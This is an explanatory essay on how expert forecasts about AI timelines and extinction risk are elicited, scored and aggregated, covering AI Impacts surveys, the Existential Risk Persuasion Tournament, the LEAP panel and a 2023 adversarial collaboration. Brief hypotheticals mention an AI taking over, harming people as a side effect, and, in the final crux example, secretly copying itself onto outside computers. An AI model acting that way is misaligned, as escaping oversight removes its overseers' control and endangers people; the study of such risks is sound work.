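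Most panelists would be somewhere between these extremes. Suppose one gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share this panelist should expect is:

0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%

Here the answer is five points above the belief. When the probability of rapid progress is low, even a few mistaken votes push the answer above the belief.

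The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected the report to describe a share of panelists, but the correction doesn't show what they believed about AI progress. Some of them probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster has said that he did. The 23% is therefore probably a mix of predicted votes and ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

The institute had a sensible reason for asking about votes. People may well disagree in 2030 about which description came true, but a vote has a definite result that the institute can use to score forecasts. To get both the panelist's own estimate and a forecast it can score, the institute could ask for the panelist's probability first and the predicted vote second.

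Panelists also couldn't choose "none of these". Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours in 2025. Someone who expected less than that had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. The average expert predicted that 28% of the panel would choose it, but this shouldn't be read as support for everything in the description.

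### Follow-up questions and leading questions

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 206 of 2,752 people gave at least one logically impossible answer, such as a 50% chance within 10 years and a 30% chance within 20. Some seem to have thought they should divide 100% among the periods. Grace and colleagues could only throw these answers out. An interviewer could have pointed out that the next 20 years include the next 10, and asked whether the person wanted to change anything. An interviewer could also catch people who misunderstood the question but gave a possible answer, which data cleaning can't do.

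In another survey question, respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding. So many answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected a misunderstanding, but it had no way to ask them. The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is a much larger puzzle. An interviewer could ask which occupation the person has in mind, which part of it a machine couldn't do, and whether that part is also a "task". A few dozen such interviews might explain more of the gap than another thousand questionnaires.

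Survey teams already use interviews to check how people understand their questions before a survey starts. AI Impacts had test respondents take its survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. This improves new questions more than old ones, because rewording an old question would spoil the comparison with earlier years.

The interviewer's freedom to rephrase can also distort the answers. "How worried are you about losing control of AI?" assumes that the person is worried, while "What do you expect to happen as AI improves?" doesn't. The results from the three extinction questions suggest that people may give a higher probability of extinction if the interviewer has just spent ten minutes on loss of control. Splitting 25 interviewees into two groups to compare wordings would rarely reveal an effect of this size.

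An interviewer can influence an answer without asking a leading question. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person recalled two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI. The commenter noticed afterward that they had unintentionally given unusually low figures for the next ten years. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a pressure that an anonymous web form mostly avoids. An AI builder talking to an enthusiastic podcast host could feel pressure to give higher figures.

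Interviewers can limit these problems by starting with open questions and then asking everyone the important questions in the same words. They should write down each person's first number before discussing it, then ask how the person understood the question. If the number changes, they can publish both numbers along with the exact question.

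## Turning many answers into one number

AI Impacts calculated its date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from the answers of 1,714 people who often disagreed by decades. Combining answers can improve a forecast. On the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* But different reasonable ways of combining answers can give very different results for questions about extinction.

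### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Take someone who gave HLMI a 10% chance within five years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. These happen to be the median answers among the respondents who named years, so this is a fairly typical forecast. To get a probability for every other year as well, the organisers fitted a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%:

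F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) × θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) × e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years. The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, including how slowly it starts to rise, and *θ* stretches it over more or fewer years. Γ(k), the gamma function, makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. A computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make the total squared error as small as possible:

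[F(5) − 0.1]² + [F(20) − 0.5]² + [F(50) − 0.9]²

For this respondent, a *k* of about 1.6 and a *θ* of about 15.5 years give 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5%, all within a percentage point of the person's actual answers. The curve also gives estimates the person never gave, such as a 24% chance within ten years.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used this method for AI Impacts' 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the later surveys kept it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that they never explained why they chose the gamma distribution. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't match three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. Squared error allows this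 because it treats a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad everywhere on the curve. Adamczewski's analysis suggests that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

The poor fits have very little effect on the headline date. The combined forecast didn't change much when Adamczewski tried a different measure of error, other standard distributions, and flexible curves that pass through all three answers. He doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. The flexible curves are his own proprietary product, so he had no obvious reason to play down their effect.

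### Averaging the curves

The organisers then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year:

Average F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

If the organisers averaged the years that people named, a few extreme answers would dominate the result. Some respondents said that HLMI would "never" reach a given probability, which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. Among people who named years, the median wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Four answers of "never" among the 875 people in that group would be enough to produce that mean. When the organisers average probabilities instead, each of those four people can lower the result for any year by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

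An average curve can still describe a forecast that nobody holds. Suppose half of a group is sure HLMI will arrive within ten years, and the other half is sure it will take more than a century. The average probability is 50% from the tenth year to the hundredth, although nobody is uncertain about any of those years. The answers on full automation of labor (FAOL) look a little like this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%.

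One alternative is to take the median probability for each year. The median curve is lower than the mean curve in the early years and higher in the later ones, so the group looks more certain about the timing. Adamczewski prefers the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years, but he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

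His larger change was to merge the answers about tasks (HLMI) with the answers about occupations (FAOL), giving the two questions equal weight.

| Answers combined | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI) | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL) | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

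(The FAOL date of 2110 is from Adamczewski's recalculation, and the survey paper gives 2116.)

The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, about when the published HLMI forecast reaches 50%. Nearly all of that shift comes from adding the occupation answers, because Adamczewski's other changes barely moved the 50% dates for the two separate questions. The FAOL date is as late as 2843 because the mean includes sceptics. If enough people give a low probability even for the distant future, the average can't reach 80% until their curves rise.

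Adamczewski argues that the two questions ask about nearly the same thing, and that readers given two dates will pick the one they like. He checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one also gave the later FAOL date. He also notes that the HLMI date already combines two answer formats that separately gave dates 17 years apart.

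Merging the two published dates makes selective quotation harder, but it also hides the 69-year gap between them, which is one of the best reasons to distrust both. If one question misled people, the merged date still gives their mistaken answers half the weight.

### Combining estimates of risk

Each person gives a single probability for extinction risk, so these estimates don't need a curve. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%.

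A third method, the geometric mean of odds, starts by turning each probability *p* into odds, *o* = p / (1 − p). It multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Combined probability = O / (1 + O)

The odds for the five answers are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0358, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.5%. Changing one answer at a time shows what each method responds to:

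| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The lowest becomes one in a million | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| The lowest becomes zero | 5% | 13.2% | 0% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 5% | 23.0% | 8.2% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answers and barely changes whether someone puts the risk at one in a thousand or one in a million. The geometric mean of odds responds to ratios, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% affects it about as much as a drop from 50% to 9%, and one person who gives an extremely small probability can lower it a lot. The median ignores how extreme the other answers are. If the two highest answers both became 99%, the median would still be 5%.

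The median can stay the same when opinion changes. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%.

The right method depends partly on why people disagree. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give 1% and 10%, when nobody knows which to trust. The post favours the mean, 5.5%, over the geometric mean of odds, 3.2%. The mean is correct if one expert is exactly right and each is equally likely to be that expert. The choice of method can affect decisions. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a billion. The mean is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about one in 95,000. A sensible driver who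 couldn't tell which engineer was right would stay off the bridge.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when very low answers reflect real knowledge. If one of two equally careful engineers has seen a recent inspection and the other hasn't, the first engineer's answer should move the result a lot. This method has generally beaten the mean on political and other questions that have since resolved, but those tests are weak evidence of how it performs on probabilities as small as one in a million. Adamczewski warns against using it unless one can take extreme answers at face value.

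He couldn't use it for the survey's dates, because too many of the fitted curves had effectively reached 0% or 100%. When he raised every probability below about 10% to that level and lowered every one above about 90% to that level, the result roughly matched the ordinary mean, so using the mean on these data is a bit like limiting everyone's confidence to about 90%.

For estimates of extinction risk, the median is the safest single figure because a few careless or extreme answers can't move it far. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should also look at the mean, because it better reflects the answers of a substantial minority who expect disaster and may be right.

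### The spread behind a single figure

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a reanalysis of the 2022 tournament's data, shows how much a summary figure can hide. It covers 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 from superforecasters and domain experts, and expresses each as a constant yearly risk. Converted back to the whole period, and leaving out answers of exactly zero, they were:

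| Position among the non-zero forecasts | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | About 1 in a million |
| Median | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |
| Highest | 92% |

The forecast at the 95th percentile is about 390,000 times the one at the 5th. The choice of method for combining the forecasts changes the result much less, by a factor of up to about 22. In yearly terms, the mean was 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%.

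Seven people answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. The reanalysis excluded them because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. The seven probably meant that the risk was tiny, but a single zero would have made the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other 162 people answered. Excluding the zeros meant that an answer of "0" had no influence on the result, even though an answer of "1 in 100 billion" lowered it sharply.

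Small groups add another kind of uncertainty. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 3%, but Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. The organisers calculated it by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random groups from the actual answers to see how much the median varies. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, with an interval from 0.10% to 0.75%.

Such an interval measures uncertainty about the average, but readers can easily mistake it for the range of opinion. In the AI Impacts charts, the band around the average curve is narrow, and narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute the change to a larger number of respondents, not to greater agreement. Respondents disagreed widely even when they read the same HLMI question and answered in the same format. Their median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, but 15% of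 them gave 4% or less and another 15% gave 75% or more.

A combined date can also hide differences between groups. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. The figure was 30 years for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years for those who took it in North America. A different mix of respondents would therefore have produced a different combined date, even if no one's forecast had changed.

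### When readers do the averaging

A collection of interviews with AI builders usually gives no combined figure. This avoids the problems with curves and averages, but readers who want an overall impression will form one anyway, often from the most quotable answers. If a journalist interviewed the five people in the example above and printed only the 0.1% and the 50%, a reader who averaged the two would get about 25%, which is five times the median and nearly twice the mean of all five answers.

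The two dates that Martin Ford published with the interviewees' names, 2029 and 2200, average about 2115. That is close to the average for all 18 dates only because one was unusually early and the other unusually late.

Some public statements can't be averaged. Evan Hubinger's "above 10%", for example, could mean 11% or 60%. Someone compiling interviews could instead list every estimate with its exact event and deadline, including the unremarkable ones, and say who declined to give a number. People quote surveys selectively too, but a reader who sees only the HLMI date can look up the FAOL date. If an interviewer cut an estimate for being dull, it may not be available anywhere.

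## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

No method of averaging can correct hurried answers, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid superforecasters and domain experts to research and debate the same questions for months in 2022. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks for less time at once but runs a survey about once a month, so researchers can see how members' views change.

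### Recruitment and the four stages

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied existential risks and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had improved forecasts in a randomised trial. The lowest payment works out at roughly $40 to $55 an hour for someone who put in the minimum hours. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought there was too little money or prestige to attract the very best experts. He wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he encountered only a small fraction of the participants.

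The final group had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar swaps these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or long-run risks in general. A commenter on Hadshar's post pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have been more worried about AI than AI researchers in general.

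Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described the tournament's four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

1. Each participant made forecasts without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
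3. The organisers combined the teams so that superforecasters and experts could debate with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members made any final changes.

Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts. They also gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so that persuasive but misleading arguments would not win.

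All participants had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction.

### What the two groups forecast

The final medians for AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) were:

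| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 30 domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | 29 domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. In a follow-up survey that assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' median for human extinction by 2200 was 7%, little more than double the superforecasters' 3%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could become dangerous.

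For 2100, the groups also disagreed less about whether a catastrophe would cause extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%. Dividing medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that both groups thought most AI catastrophes would stop short of extinction.

Hadshar collected the teams' reasons. Several thought it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. But one team noted that an AI might kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, in which case remote villagers would be no safer than anyone else.

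Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Karger noted that people can estimate the risk from such causes using historical data, which don't exist for advanced AI.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but less likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Despite the superforecasters' low estimates for AI, both groups gave it the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an additional $10,000 among the risks.

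### Why so few people changed their minds

Some participants did persuade others. McCluskey raised his estimate of the chance of extinction from non-human causes from 0.01% to 2% after someone suggested that an alien invasion would count and the organisers agreed. An expert who commented on his post recalled convincing quite a few people that risks were higher than they had thought, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, but said this made little difference overall.

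On AI risk, McCluskey reports that the domain experts and superforecasters converged a little, even though the superforecasters became more sceptical during the discussions, so the experts must have moved more. The experts also cut their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2030 from $10 billion to $180 million. By 2023, McCluskey had seen an estimate of up to $150 million for one planned model, so the discussion had probably persuaded the experts to adopt a worse forecast.

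McCluskey, one of the participants, thought the discussions were useful for a couple of weeks, but they continued for nearly three months. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and to look at more if they could. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also found the website too complicated and thought the summaries that teams wrote for each other added almost nothing.

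Another participant recalled that people had already been working for months when experts and superforecasters met, and that nobody had to post in the forum at that stage. A third wanted video calls because written comments seemed a poor way to explore such complicated disagreements.

Experts also dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters, 51% compared with 19%. Thirty-three superforecasters answered an optional question on the computing power used in AI experiments, but only two domain experts and five other experts did. McCluskey suspects that being outnumbered put mild pressure on the experts, which would fit the direction their forecasts moved.

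Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological reason for the lack of convergence: people may look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. But someone who honestly expects dangerous AI in 2060 would show the same pattern.

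Poor discussion could also explain the result, and the tournament alone can't rule it out. The institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration tested this by having a smaller group debate AI risk in more depth.

The background material may have influenced participants before they began to argue. Another comment on Hadshar's post lists the seven earlier estimates of AI risk that participants saw, four of which were exactly 5%. The commenter suspects that experts were reluctant to give numbers far from that. This might have affected the experts' answers, but the superforecasters saw the same list and gave much lower estimates.

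### Scoring forecasts against events

For questions that resolve by 2030, the tournament used what McCluskey calls a fairly standard scoring rule. The best-known rule of this kind for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

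To see why this encourages honesty, let *q* be the probability that the forecaster really believes. The score they should expect after reporting *p* is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only (p − q)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when the report equals the belief. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%.

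The rule works less well for very small risks. If someone believes an event has a one-in-a-million chance but carelessly writes 1%, the expected score gets worse by only about 0.0001, compared with 0.04 for the exaggeration about rain. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has almost no reason to work out which number is right. The tournament groups' medians for extinction by 2030 were even closer together, at 0.02% and 0.0001%, so their Brier scores would be practically the same if humanity survives.

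### Scoring forecasts for 2100

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030, because organisers cannot wait until 2100 to award prizes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). In its original form, the organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into independent groups, and ask each person to predict the *other* group's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes.

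The paper's example of how this could encourage honest work has Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if all three answers match. If all three expect each other to be lazy, they can win by answering 0, and none of them gains by working harder.

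Suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three will. If they also expect careful people to reach the same answer, they have to do the modelling too, because that is the best way to predict what someone else who has done it will say.

The assumption that careful people will agree is doubtful for AI extinction, since the experts' and superforecasters' medians for 2100 differ by a factor of eight. In the paper's mathematical model, forecasters care about the truth with weight α and about matching others with weight π. Written as a weighted average, a forecaster's best answer is:

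f = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

Someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the others to average 1% should report 5.5% if accuracy and matching the others count equally. If matching counts three times as much, the best answer falls to 3.25%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that each forecaster has independent, unbiased information and so expects the others' average to equal their own estimate. That assumption fails for a worried AI researcher who knows that a team of superforecasters will probably give lower estimates.

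Karger and colleagues discuss several other ways the method could fail, including that a forecaster might ignore useful information if the other group is unlikely to have it. To prevent this, they suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts people might overlook, but much of the dispute about extinction from AI is over arguments both sides have already heard.

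A randomised experiment tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win it for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group was only entered in a lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding matching.

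That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder on short-run questions. But the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for an accuracy prize, so trying to match their forecasts also meant trying to be accurate. Nobody in the 2022 tournament could win a prize for being right about 2100, and a group could share a mistaken view and still predict each other's answers perfectly.

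According to Hadshar, participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and the reciprocal score depended on those predictions. This reduced the pressure to conform, because someone could report a 20% risk of extinction and still get a perfect score by correctly predicting that most people would say much less. But the score didn't directly reward careful thought about one's own forecast. McCluskey remembered the rule as rewarding people whose own forecasts matched the median, and he worried that it encouraged groupthink. If others misunderstood it in the same way, some may have changed their own forecasts for no reason.

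People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. For human extinction from AI by 2100, the median estimate was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of experts. This is weak evidence against widespread conformity, because people copying others should have ended up near the overall medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

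Participants' scores for predicting what other people would say give little reason to prefer the lower estimates of AI risk. The top-scoring fifth of experts contained only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may have known each other for years. They were no better than experts at predicting what experts would say.

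### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in 2025 with about 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Most of the public group had already been active in other studies, and the organisers weight the group's answers to match the US population. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the aim as recording what each group believes about AI and why, so panelists give reasons as well as numbers.

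A standing panel makes it possible to tell whether answers changed because members changed their minds or because the membership changed. In spring 2026, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first survey. Panelists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to compare technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

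Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which halved the gap between the groups. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, so opinion changed modestly over the nine months. Because the same people answered both times, this is better evidence of change than a comparison of two surveys with different respondents.

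### When the panel expects AGI

The same survey, run from April to May 2026, produced the experts' AGI date of 2050. The question compared AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. That would be a harder test in one respect, so anyone who quotes the results should use the full definition.

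The superforecasters, like the experts, gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, their median year was 2047, three years before the experts'. The difference is small for such an uncertain forecast, but superforecasters were no longer the group that expected slower progress. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the experts' median date and nine years before the public's.

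The AGI question was new, so these dates can't show how far the panel's timelines have moved since 2025.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

From May to June 2026, LEAP asked about the risk of AI catastrophe under different assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress.

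Speed alone may not explain why the experts' estimate of catastrophe is five times as high under faster progress. Karger and colleagues' 2021 paper illustrates the problem with mask mandates. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths in a world with a mandate while believing that the mandate saves lives. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be more likely in a world where countries are racing and regulation is weak, and those conditions could be dangerous in themselves. The experts did argue that speed itself adds to the risk because society would have less time to adapt, but their estimates don't show how much of the fivefold difference comes from speed.

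Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

The next survey, in June and July, asked about benefits. The median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. An expert can reasonably expect both longer lives and a higher risk of catastrophe from the same technology. Asking only about harm, or only about benefits, would make the panel look more pessimistic or more optimistic than it is.

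### Comparing 2022 with 2026

These are the experts' medians for AI catastrophe in the tournament and on the LEAP panel:

| Deadline | Tournament, 2022 | LEAP, slow progress, 2026 | LEAP, rapid progress, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

The LEAP experts asked to assume rapid progress gave about the same risk for 2050 and 2100 as the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. This doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried. LEAP has many more experts and includes economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's figures come from about 30 AI specialists in a group with strong links to effective altruism. The tournament's experts had also debated for months, and the 2030 deadline was eight years away for them but less than five for LEAP.

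The institute's summary of the 2026 survey doesn't include superforecaster medians for AI catastrophe to compare with the 2.13% from 2022. It does include their median probability that AI will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by 2050, which was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts. This shows that superforecasters are willing to predict serious harm from AI, but the event is so much smaller than the death of 10% of humanity that the forecast is little evidence of how likely they think catastrophe is.

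Superforecasters' expectations about AI progress have changed more clearly. In 2022, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while domain experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They also expected transformative AI later than a model by Ajeya Cotra implied, even when it used their own forecasts of computing costs and spending, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than its experts did. The definitions differ, and the two groups of superforecasters may have few members in common. But AI had advanced faster than the 2022 group predicted, which would be a good reason to expect AGI sooner.

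## Adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters

Some critics of the 2022 tournament thought the two sides hadn't debated AI enough, or nobody had made a good case for worry. In an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested both ideas on 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

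### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put it above 10%. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general.

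The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when it turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

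| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it's doubtful that they moved towards the other side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate explains only part of this small change. Three of the six cited news that governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned that the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived was a less bleak precedent than expected. A fifth said the forum had drawn attention to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, and the sixth gave no reason.

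### How to measure a crux

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field in which feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A crux that resolves by 2030 is an attempt at such a stand-in. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour each.

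Call the catastrophe *U* and the possible crux *C*. Each participant gave the probability of *C* and the probability of *U* if *C* happened. The organisers calculated the remaining number:

P(U, given not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U, given C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Their first measure, the *value of information*, is the change one person should expect in their own belief. It uses a distance between a new estimate *p* and an old one *q*, which is zero if the estimate stays the same:

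D(p, q) = p × log₁₀(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

The value of information weights the two possible changes by their probabilities:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U, given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U, given not C), P(U)]

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw formula scores the change from 15% to 18% almost nine times higher. The change from 0.1% to 0.2% scores higher only when each score is divided by the most that person could learn, which is the score for finding out whether *U* will happen. The organisers also report scores as percentages of this maximum, which are therefore easier to compare between groups.

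The other measure, the *value of discrimination*, is the expected change in the gap between two people with estimates *a* and *b*:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD = G now − [w × G if C happens + (1 − w) × G if it doesn't]

The weight *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for *C*. It is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back into a probability. A positive result means they should expect to disagree less once *C* resolves.

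Suppose Nora is worried about AI and Leo isn't, and the crux is whether an AI will secretly copy itself onto outside computers by 2030.

| | Chance of the event | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it doesn't | Risk estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Leo | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

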